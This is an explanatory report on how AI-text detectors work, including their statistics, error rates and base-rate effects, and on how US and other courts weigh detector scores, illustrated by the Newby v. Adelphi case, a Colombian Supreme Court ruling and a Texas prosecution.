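# Machine-text detectors as forensic evidence in disinformation investigations

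## What a text detector measures and what its score can show

An AI-text detector is software that scores a passage of text for how likely it is that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote it. The score is based on the text alone. Investigators, social media platforms and litigants now cite such scores as evidence of AI use in influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to sway opinion, often through fake accounts or fake news outlets.

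"The operation used AI" can mean four different things. Attribution, the general word for a claim about origin, covers all of them:

1. A machine wrote the text, and no person did.
2. A particular model wrote it, for instance a version of GPT or Llama.
3. A particular person or group ran the model.
4. A particular sponsor, such as a government or a company, stood behind whoever ran it.

A detector provides evidence only about whether a machine wrote a text. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) treats that as a separate problem from identifying which of the known candidate models produced it. Most evidence about the operator and the sponsor lies outside the text. *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) lists some places to look: reporters who take jobs inside troll farms, interviews with propagandists,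 AI companies' logs, and the work of intelligence agencies.

Even the first claim is harder to support than a percentage on a screen suggests, and the reasons start with how detectors work.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram are classifiers. The developer collects a large body of human writing, prompts many language models to produce similar kinds of text, and labels every text with its origin. A neural network outputs a number for each possible label, and training adjusts its weights until the right label tends to get the highest number. The developer then fixes the weights and runs the network on texts of unknown origin. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set that includes 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles. The network gives each document three probabilities, for human, AI and mixed.

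*SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for scientific papers, spells out how such outputs become a verdict. The network gives each stretch of text three raw numbers: z₀ for human-written, z₁ for AI-generated and z₂ for AI-polished. A formula combines them into one score:

s = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) − z₀

The detector flags the text when its score, s, reaches a threshold, τ. The score rises as the combined value for the two machine labels increases relative to the value for the human label. It therefore measures how much more the passage resembles the machine-written examples than the human-written ones.

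A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, relevant or not. Adam and colleagues describe a dataset of scientific papers in which a human document was all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine document had ordinary capitals and spacing. A network trained on such data could do well by checking the spaces. Developers remove these shortcuts when they find them, but two other limits are harder to fix. Classifiers tend to overfit the kind of text they trained on, so good results on student essays are weak evidence that the same network will work on Telegram posts. They also need retraining when new models appear, as Kumarage and colleagues note.

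### Detectors that measure predictability

Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns, at every point in a text, to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When a model generates text, it picks mostly from the probable tokens, so the tokens in machine-written text tend to have higher probabilities than those in human text.

The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, here in its logarithmic form:

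log PPL(s) = −(1/L) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ)

In this formula, s is the text, L is the number of tokens in it, xᵢ is the token at position i, cᵢ is everything before that position, and p is the probability the model assigns to xᵢ given cᵢ. The result would be about 0.7 if the model assigned every token a probability of one half, and about 3.0 if it assigned every token a probability of one in twenty.

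Perplexity alone makes a poor detector because it depends as much on a text's subject as on its writer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer was very hard to predict for a second model that had not seen the request. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector using only perplexity would have classified it as human.

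Their remedy, Binoculars, divides the surprise in the text by the surprise one should expect at that point from any model. It uses two closely related models with predictions p₁ and p₂:

log X-PPL(s) = −(1/L) · Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | cᵢ) · log p₂(v | cᵢ)

B(s) = log PPL₁(s) / log X-PPL(s)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and PPL₁ is the perplexity under the model with predictions p₁. The cross-perplexity, X-PPL, measures how unlikely one model's predicted tokens are, on average, under the other model. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels. A low B suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901.

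Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous human texts, and three scored as machine-written, including the US Constitution at 0.76. Language models have seen the Constitution so often that they predict it almost word for word. Hans and colleagues regard this as the correct behaviour for a machine-text detector, since the score estimates how likely it is that a similar model could have produced the text. An investigator wants to know whether a model did produce it, and the two questions can have different answers for boilerplate, slogans and much-copied statements.

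DetectGPT, from Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, uses predictability in another way. Its premise is that a model's own output sits near a local peak of that model's probability, so that almost any small rewording makes it less probable, whereas rewording a human text may push the probability up or down. The test compares the original with many altered copies:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

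Here x is the passage, x̃ is an altered copy, p is the probability under the suspected model, and d is the drop in log-probability from the passage to its copies. To make each copy, the program blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model fills the gaps. Mitchell and colleagues averaged over 100 copies, divided d by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities, and flagged the passage if the result exceeded a threshold. The "probability curvature" in the paper's title refers to the way probability falls on all sides of a peak. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, an openly available model of the time, a random machine article had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random human one, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this kind.

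In its pure form, the test needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to the text. ChatGPT did not provide these in 2023, so an investigator often has to score the text with another model. Later sections cover two other techniques. One is to have a model rewrite the text and measure how much changes. The other is to check for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider puts into text as the model generates it.

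### Thresholds and error rates

Every one of these methods ends in a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the number becomes a flag. The choice fixes two rates:

- The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags.

A stricter threshold lowers both the share of machine texts a detector catches and the share of human texts it wrongly flags. *Who Writes What* (2025) reprints false positive rates from RAID, a large public benchmark. GLTR, an early predictability-based tool, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. A GLTR flag is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows the threshold.

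A false positive rate applies to a particular detector, threshold and kind of text, and it can change when any of these changes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open classifier from the firm Pangram to a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives a formula for how the false positive rate of a threshold set on long passages shifts as the passages get shorter, as happens when an essay detector is used on social media posts.

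### Why the base rate matters

Both rates are calculated from texts of known origin. An investigator has a flagged text of unknown origin and needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts in all the material tested.

If 1% of 100,000 posts are machine-written, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag 900 of the 1,000 machine-written posts and 990 of the 99,000 human posts. Of its 1,890 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 48%. The detector classifies 99% of human posts correctly, yet more than half the posts it flags are human. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, the number of wrong flags falls to 99 and the precision rises to about 90%.

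The same arithmetic for other base rates, with the true positive rate held at 90%:

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 24% | 97% | 99.6% |

The last row roughly matches the web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. That figure does not apply to the posts of a particular network of accounts, where the share could be near zero or near one. Investigators seldom know this share. They can argue for a high base rate if they chose the accounts because of other signs of automation, but a careful report would then state that its conclusion rests partly on those signs.

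### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a standard way to keep the test result apart from the prior suspicion. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if a machine wrote the text, divided by its probability if a person did. For a flag, that is the true positive rate over the false positive rate. It converts the odds before the test into the odds after it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

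In the first example the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. With 1% of posts machine-written, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 90 to 99, which is a probability of 90/189, or 48%, as before.

The framework also separates the analyst's role from the court's. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), the forensic analyst estimates the ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The prior odds represent what the judge or jury believed before hearing that evidence, according to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026). An analyst who testifies that a text is "probably AI" has supplied the prior odds as well as the ratio, which goes beyond the analyst's job.

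A likelihood ratio of 90 for "flagged" is an average over all texts above the threshold. The ratio may be not much above 1 for a text that barely crossed the threshold and in the thousands for one that scored far above it. The exact score is therefore better evidence than the flag, provided that someone has measured how often human and machine texts get that score.

The denominator of the ratio causes more trouble in practice because it depends on which population of human writers is assumed. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist working in a second language differ in the very features that detectors pick up. Human editing can also shift scores in either direction. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with professionally edited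 versions, and the same edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. A ratio measured on American news stories may be badly wrong for a Nigerian activist's posts, and benchmark texts are often unlike the writing of the people accused in influence investigations.

There is a ceiling as well. If human and machine writing overlap at all, some errors are unavoidable. With equal prior odds, Schnell gives the lowest average error that any detector could reach as

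½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. Certainty about a given text would require that no person could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. Strong evidence remains possible under this ceiling. Proof from the wording alone does not.

### What "98% AI" means

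A score of "98% AI-generated" may be a 98% probability that a machine wrote the text, as most people assume, but Schnell lists other possibilities: a raw model score converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a rank relative to some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. Adam and colleagues, writing about their competitors, note that a score of 50% from a two-way classifier might mean certainty that half the text is AI, or 50% confidence that all of it is. Pangram 4, a current commercial detector, returns the fractions of a text that it judges AI-written, AI-assisted and human, which are not probabilities of authorship. *IdeaLens* (2026) counts a text as AI if the first fraction plus half the second reaches 0.5, but this sum is not a probability of authorship either.

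Suppose the score is a calibrated probability. The maker has checked it on a collection that is half human-written and half machine-written, and exactly 98 in 100 of the texts that scored 98% were machine-written. Because the prior odds in that collection were even, a score of 98% carries a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49. If the same detector is used on the stream of posts in which 1% are machine-written, the posterior odds for a post that scores 98% are 49 to 99. The probability that the post is machine-written is then about 33%, although the software still displays 98%.

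GPTZero remaps its raw outputs, changing low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" verdicts to "human", because false accusations do more harm than misses. On an internal benchmark of 27,000 samples, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 7.4 percentage points without remapping and 7.0 with it. Remapping is a sensible policy for a product that teachers use, but it means that the displayed score reflects a decision about which errors to prefer. An expert witness should be able to explain that decision.

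### Several flags from one source

Investigators rarely rest a case on one post. They might test fifty articles from a website, find that the detector flags thirty, and conclude that chance cannot explain the result. If the detector's errors were independent, investigators could multiply the likelihood ratios of the flags. Two flags with a ratio of 90 each would give a combined ratio of 8,100, which would turn prior odds of 1 to 99 into about 82 to 1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) relies on this kind of multiplication for its main result, that even a small difference between human and machine writing becomes detectable with enough samples.

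Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a false positive on one human text doesn't change the chance of a false positive on the next. Texts from one source share an author, an editor, a subject and often a page layout. Nearly every flag on the pre-2022 web pages was an error. Visokay and colleagues found that these false positives clustered within websites, and they suspect that site templates caused them. In the extreme case, thirty flagged articles with the same template count as one observation, and the ratio stays at 90.

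A detector's errors on texts by the same person are not always strongly dependent. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on essays that applicants to a master's program had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. On its looser setting, which also counts "mixed" verdicts, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays from 2022 and at least one essay for 11.9% of that year's applicants. Independent errors across five essays would have given about 13%, so these errors were close to independent, perhaps because each essay answered a different question. At these rates, an investigator who tested five texts per person and reported anyone with at least one flag would falsely accuse about four times as many people as one who tested a single text per person.

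Texts that the detector does not flag are also evidence. A non-flag from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so one flag and one non-flag together give a ratio of about 9, even if the errors are independent. A report that includes only the flagged articles omits the evidence against machine authorship.

A second detector helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. On 1.77 million human-written English pages, the open Pangram classifier and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so a flag from both is much stronger evidence than a flag from one. Pangram 4 and the open Pangram model, which come from the same company, tended to miss the same machine-written texts. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it "would count the same evidence twice".

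### Mixed authorship

Much real text has both a human and a machine author, unlike the texts discussed so far. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) sorts the possibilities by how much the person contributes. At the low end, a user asks for a story and accepts whatever the model produces. Further along, the user supplies a headline and a message to convey. In other cases, a person writes all the content and the model translates, summarises or polishes it, or a person edits a machine draft or writes some sections and leaves others to the model. The paper also describes "cyborg" accounts, where software produces most of the posts and a person steps in to answer replies.

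When an operator drafts a post in one language and publishes a model's translation of it, the argument is human but the model produced every word. Whether "AI wrote this" is true of the published post depends on the definition, and definitions differ. GPTZero labels human text as AI if a model has polished it. Visokay and colleagues count as AI any text that a model generated or revised. The *IdeaLens* rule gives AI-assisted passages half weight. Schnell writes the label on a training text as a function Y = g(Z) of the text's full history Z, and points out that a detector can be excellent at recovering Y while g has little to do with what the user wants to know.

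Detectors that measure different things can disagree about the same text. One collection of essays and scientific texts includes 258 pieces that people co-wrote with current language models. The models supplied a median of 77% of the words. The open Pangram classifier, which was trained to detect partial AI involvement, flagged 94.2% of these pieces, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. An opposing expert could therefore run Binoculars on a text that Pangram had flagged and honestly report that Binoculars did not flag it. For a claim to hold up, the investigator needs to specify what the machine is supposed to have done, for instance that a model produced most of the wording, and use a detector that has been tested on that question.

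### Machine-written is not the same as false or coordinated

Even if an investigator shows that a model wrote a set of posts, the purpose of the posts remains unknown. Kumarage and colleagues note that neither detecting machine text nor identifying the model gives any insight into intent. Models can write accurate news summaries, and people can invent events such as massacres without using one. Showing coordination requires evidence of who controls the accounts and how they behave together, which the wording of one post seldom reveals. Goldstein and Lohn therefore treat discovering an influence operation and detecting AI text as separate challenges. Investigators have long exposed networks of fake accounts that posted human-written text.

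The spread of AI writing has widened this gap. When hardly anyone used language models, machine-written political posts were unusual enough to justify a closer look. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, AI text was most common on the least connected sites of the web, including those of roofing contractors, dog-walking services and local clubs. The high base rate makes a flag more likely to be correct (see the table above), but it also makes a correct flag less useful for telling a covert campaign from a small business that uses a chatbot.

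## What courts require of a detector, and three disputes that tested one

In a US trial, the judge decides whether a jury may hear scientific or technical evidence, including a detector score offered to prove that a machine wrote a text. Judges apply tests that are decades older than language models. Under these tests, the judge considers whether anyone has shown that the method behind an opinion works, and whether the witness used it properly on the material in the case.

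### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The oldest standard comes from *Frye v. United States*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1923. A murder defendant wanted an expert to testify that he had passed a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court refused to allow the testimony because a scientific method must first be generally accepted in its field. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use this standard.

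Federal courts moved on in 1993 with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over a morning-sickness drug that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine reliability for themselves and suggested five things to look at:

1. whether people can test the method, and have done so;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
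4. whether standards control how people use it;
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

These factors are a guide, and a judge can give one more weight than another. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the duty to all technical experts, which would include an analyst who runs detection software.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help whoever decides the facts, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that all four are met. Judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence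 Rules* that the rule was changed because many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, to be argued in front of the jury. A judge who follows the amended rule can't admit a doubtful detector score and leave its error rate for cross-examination.

The fourth requirement is probably the hardest for a detector to meet. A tool that works well on student essays may still be of little use to a court assessing forty-word posts in Ukrainian.

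In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI text analyst point out similarities between the disputed writings and the defendant's known ones. It barred him from naming the defendant as the author because his method had no known error rate and no recognised standard. A judge could treat a detector the same way, letting an expert explain what the software measured but not conclude that a machine wrote the text.

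### The Daubert factors and a detector that keeps changing

If the maker of a commercial detector keeps its weights and training data private and periodically replaces the model to keep up with new language models, each replacement causes trouble in court.

On the testing factor, anyone with an account can submit texts of known origin and count the detector's mistakes, but the count applies only to the version tested. Suppose an investigator scores fifty articles in March, the maker replaces the model in May, and the opposing expert runs tests in September. If the expert finds many false positives, nobody can tell whether the March version made them too, unless the maker has kept it available. The investigator can reduce this problem by running human-written control texts of the same language, length and kind on the same day as the disputed articles, and saving every output and version number.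 A detector with published weights avoids the problem, because both sides can run the identical model years later.

Peer review raises a similar difficulty because each paper evaluates a particular version of a detector on particular texts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases and used the commercial detector Pangram to look for AI text in a sample of complaints. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their confidence in Pangram rested on one working paper, whose benchmark included no legal text. The objection about the number of studies had weakened somewhat by late 2026, when independent researchers had run Pangram's products on web pages, admissions essays and court complaints. The objection about the kind of text still holds, and it would apply equally to an investigator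 who relied on an essay benchmark to judge Telegram posts.

A court needs the detector's error rate for the version, threshold and kind of text in the case. The rate a maker advertises usually comes from the maker's own test collection. An expert who quoted the classifier's benchmark rate of 1% for the old bilingual web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested would understate the real rate almost thirtyfold.

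Standards may be the weakest point. DNA laboratories follow written protocols that fix in advance how to handle a sample and what to report. Detector users have no agreed minimum length, no common rule on whether to strip out quotations, and no duty to disclose that they tried four tools and reported one. Such choices can greatly change the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports work from November 2026 on complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in which one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on the settings. An analyst could choose a setting to get a preferred answer, so the choice needs a justification that does not depend on the result.

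General acceptance depends on who is asked and about what. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) reports that Pangram's chief executive has heard, anecdotally, that law firms use the software to check whether junior staff draft briefs with AI. That is evidence of a market, but a partner can use a rough signal to decide whom to question, while a court needs to know whether researchers accept the method as proof. Most researchers would accept that human and machine writing differ statistically, but far fewer would accept that a score alone establishes how a particular passage was written. A judge applying *Frye* would have to decide which of these propositions the score depends on.

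None of this bars detectors outright. An expert who kept to one version of the detector, chose the threshold beforehand and measured errors on comparable human-written texts could make a respectable case under Rule 702. A screenshot from a website provides almost no evidence on any of the five factors.

### Draft Rule 707 and scores offered without an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a party may offer a screenshot of a detector's result without calling one. A paralegal can paste a text into a website, print the result and testify only to having done so. Furman, who chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules, reports that Rule 702 does not clearly cover AI output that comes in directly or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin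 on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

The committee's proposed remedy is Rule 707. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The version released for public comment covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators considered too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A text detector fits this definition because it predicts where a text came from.

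The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert after all, to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. The other side would also have to get notice early enough to prepare a reply.

A committee note attached to the draft lists points for the judge to consider, and several are central to disputes about detectors. One is whether the training data represent the population in the case. For posts in Bengali, the maker would need to show that its human-written examples included text by ordinary Bengali writers. Another is whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The note also lists what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access, for instance through research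 licences. A maker whose terms of service forbid outside testing would weaken the case of any customer who later went to court.

Under the note, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that no one can explain. Most neural detectors fit this description, because an engineer can state how the network learned but not why a given paragraph scored 0.97. The party offering the output can still overcome the objection with an expert who shows how the system learned and studies that show it seldom errs. Measured performance can therefore make up for an opaque model, which makes the quality of the measurements even more important.

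Proposed Rule 707 is still a draft. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Standing Committee, which oversees Furman's committee, approved the first version for publication in June 2025, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. In May 2026 the drafters revised the text but decided not to republish it for comment, and in June the Standing Committee took no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect, counting from May.

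LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the drafters then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rules are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Bellin looks for a different solution in hearsay law. Furman's committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. For now, a lawyer who wants to exclude a bare printout has to argue from general rules that nobody wrote with detectors in mind.

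### Draft Rule 901(c) and claims of fabrication

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), which would apply when one party claims that the other's evidence is an AI fake. Today a party can authenticate an item by presenting enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, a challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The debate is mostly about video and audio, but the draft's definition of generative AI includes text.

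Leaked documents are a staple of influence operations, so a party could plausibly offer a detector flag as the first showing. The draft does not specify whether a flag would be enough. A flag should rarely be enough, because whether a machine wrote a document is a separate question from whether the document is fabricated. If an official asks ChatGPT to draft a memo and then sends it, a good detector will flag the memo even though it is authentic. The same detector will pass a false memo that a forger typed by hand.

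The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (about 1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Fakes may be more common than challenges to them, since nobody challenges a fake that goes unnoticed.

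Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text was due in November. Canadian courts already test expert evidence under *R. v. Mohan* (1994). The evidence must be relevant and tell the judge or jury something they could not work out alone, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. For novel science, Canada's Supreme Court drew on the *Daubert* factors in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000). A party relying on a detector would therefore face much the same questions in a Canadian court as in a US federal court.

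### A Colombian court runs the software itself

No expert defended a detector before a jury in any of the three disputes that follow. In one, Colombia's Supreme Court rejected an appeal after itself running the text through Winston AI, a commercial detector. Lawyers then ran the court's ruling through the same tool.

The lawyers' reply is a rough control test. If the software flags a ruling that judges wrote themselves, it is probably reacting to formal legal Spanish, and its flag on the appeal means little. But outsiders don't know how the judges and their clerks drafted the ruling, so a high score could be a false positive, or the software could have correctly detected text that a clerk generated with a chatbot. Either explanation would embarrass the court, which may be why the test appealed to lawyers, but the test can't show how often the software is wrong.

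No one can calculate an error rate from the appeal and the ruling, which are only two texts, both of disputed origin. Rulings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would make a much better control. Suppose Winston AI flagged 30 of 100 such rulings. Its false positive rate on this kind of writing would be about 30%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag would be at most 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if the detector caught every machine-written text. If it flagged none of several hundred, the lawyers' objection would be much weaker.

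A judge who runs a detector also acts like a witness. To respond to the result, the parties need to know before the ruling which version and settings the judge used and the exact text the judge submitted. When a litigant offers the score instead, the opponent at least knows whom to question.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a student, Orion Newby, filed an Article 78 petition, New York's procedure for asking a judge to review an official or institutional decision. Judge Marber of the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, granted the petition on January 28, 2026. She did so after oral argument, without holding a trial or requiring a formal answer from the university. News reports disagree about which court decided the case and at what stage, so this account follows the opinion.

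In November 2024, Newby submitted an essay for a course on world civilisation, with help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using generative AI, naming the writing assistant Grammarly. According to Oelze's report, Newby said he had used Grammarly but AI had not fabricated the essay. In his written reply, Newby denied using AI to write it. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both showed a 0% chance of AI writing.

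The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. Oelze advised him to object again. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal within two days.

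Marber asked whether the university had acted without a sound basis in reason or had failed to follow its own rules. The standard is narrow because New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline. She relied mainly on the professor's email, which at a minimum undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. She also found that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, that the officer had failed to consider the two contrary detector results, and that the appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who had made the original decision. She annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record.

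Marber reasoned that the university's code promised students a meaningful hearing and a decision on the weight of the relevant information, so the officer couldn't ignore the results from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT. She did not find that those results were right, or that Turnitin was wrong about the essay or unreliable in general. Newsday reports that Adelphi had argued in court papers that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience, but Marber didn't need to decide whether that was true.

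The three scores are hard to combine as evidence. Nobody gave the court an error rate for any of the tools on essays like this one. One of the two favourable results came from the company whose writing assistant the professor suspected Newby had used. The tools may also have disagreed because Newby had used Grammarly to correct his own prose, since some detectors count such corrections as AI writing and others do not. The opinion does not specify how much help from Grammarly would have made the essay AI-written.

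The email matters to anyone who relies on detectors because the university's case depended on a person who had looked at the score and the essay and concluded that a machine wrote it. When that person appeared to back away from that conclusion, the 100% score was not enough on its own to support the accusation.

### Pangram in a Texas prosecution

The third dispute arose in a federal criminal case in the Northern District of Texas. In October 2026, a jury had found Khalwinder Bhengura, an Indian citizen, guilty on two of three charges related to registering and voting as a noncitizen. His lawyers filed a series of motions. According to Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, Justice Department attorneys ran several of these motions through Pangram and attached the results to their own filing, where they called the case "defense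 by ChatGPT".

The results were mixed, and none showed a brief to be entirely AI-drafted. The government argued that the portions labeled human were mostly quotations from cases and evidence, so the lawyers had written "virtually nothing of substance". This reasoning is sound if the labels are accurate. Suppose Pangram labels 60% of a brief AI-written and 40% human, and quotations make up 35% of the brief, all of it in the human part. The unquoted text is then 65% of the brief, and 60/65, or about 92%, of that text is labeled AI-written. But Pangram would have to label individual passages correctly, which is harder than judging a whole document, and not mistake the stock phrases of legal writing for machine text.

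A recent local rule requires lawyers in the district to disclose AI use, and the defence had already stated in some briefs that a generative AI tool helped to prepare portions of them. The exhibits therefore added less than they might have. The open question was how much of the thinking was the lawyers' own. Mario Herrera, one of Bhengura's lawyers, said that he had reviewed and edited everything. He had turned to AI when the lead lawyer was in hospital and he had four days to prepare for trial. He also objected that Pangram "cannot determine who wrote a document, how it was written", or whether its legal arguments are correct. He is right that it can't identify the author or judge the legal arguments, but a score can be evidence of how someone wrote a document, even if it is weak evidence about the work before and after drafting.

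Judge Mark Pittman sided with the government on the quality of the filings. In the order that Koebler quotes, he criticised "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments so clearly generated by artificial intelligence". This suggests that he reached his view by reading the arguments. The quoted passage includes no detector score or ruling on Pangram's reliability. Herrera pointed out that the government had identified no false citations, and Bot Mutiny notes that Koebler's article reports no independent evaluation of the detector in the case.

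The episode shows how detector results can enter a case without meeting Rule 702. The government used the printouts to support an argument to a judge, not a jury, about the other side's conduct, and judges have wide latitude in such matters. To prove at trial that Bhengura himself had used a model to write something, prosecutors would have faced questions about versions, thresholds and legal boilerplate that nobody had to answer here.

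### How the Stanford researchers measured AI use in complaints

Two days after Koebler's article, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its RegLab described why those questions are hard to answer for court documents. Legal writing has a narrower vocabulary than ordinary prose and repeats formulas, which gives a detector less evidence. Commercial detectors may also not have been trained on legal writing. The Stanford team found that Pangram and EditLens, another detector, either failed to detect AI use automatically or needed extensive tuning.

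Tuning requires filings of known origin. The researchers could use complaints from before ChatGPT as human-written examples. For machine-written examples, they used legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges accused parties of citing fictitious decisions or admonished them for it. A lawyer could invent a precedent without AI, but that is unlikely, so these filings are about as close to confirmed AI use as court records allow. Together with a set of controls, they form a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A second tool, ScoreMix, calibrates a detector's scores and estimates what share of new filings resemble those with hallucinated citations more than the pre-ChatGPT complaints.

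An estimate of this kind can be sound even when verdicts on individual filings are not. Suppose, to simplify, that a detector flags 5% of the old filings, 85% of the hallucinated ones and 37% of this year's. If this year's filings are a mixture of the first two kinds, the machine-written share is (37 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 40%. This calculation corrects the total for the detector's known error rates, but about one flagged complaint in twelve would still be human-written, and the calculation can't identify which ones.

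Using their own, more careful method, the researchers found hardly any AI drafting in the Santa Clara complaints from 2022, but by 2026 over a third of those they examined showed signs of it. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports the same proportion for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt-collection cases.

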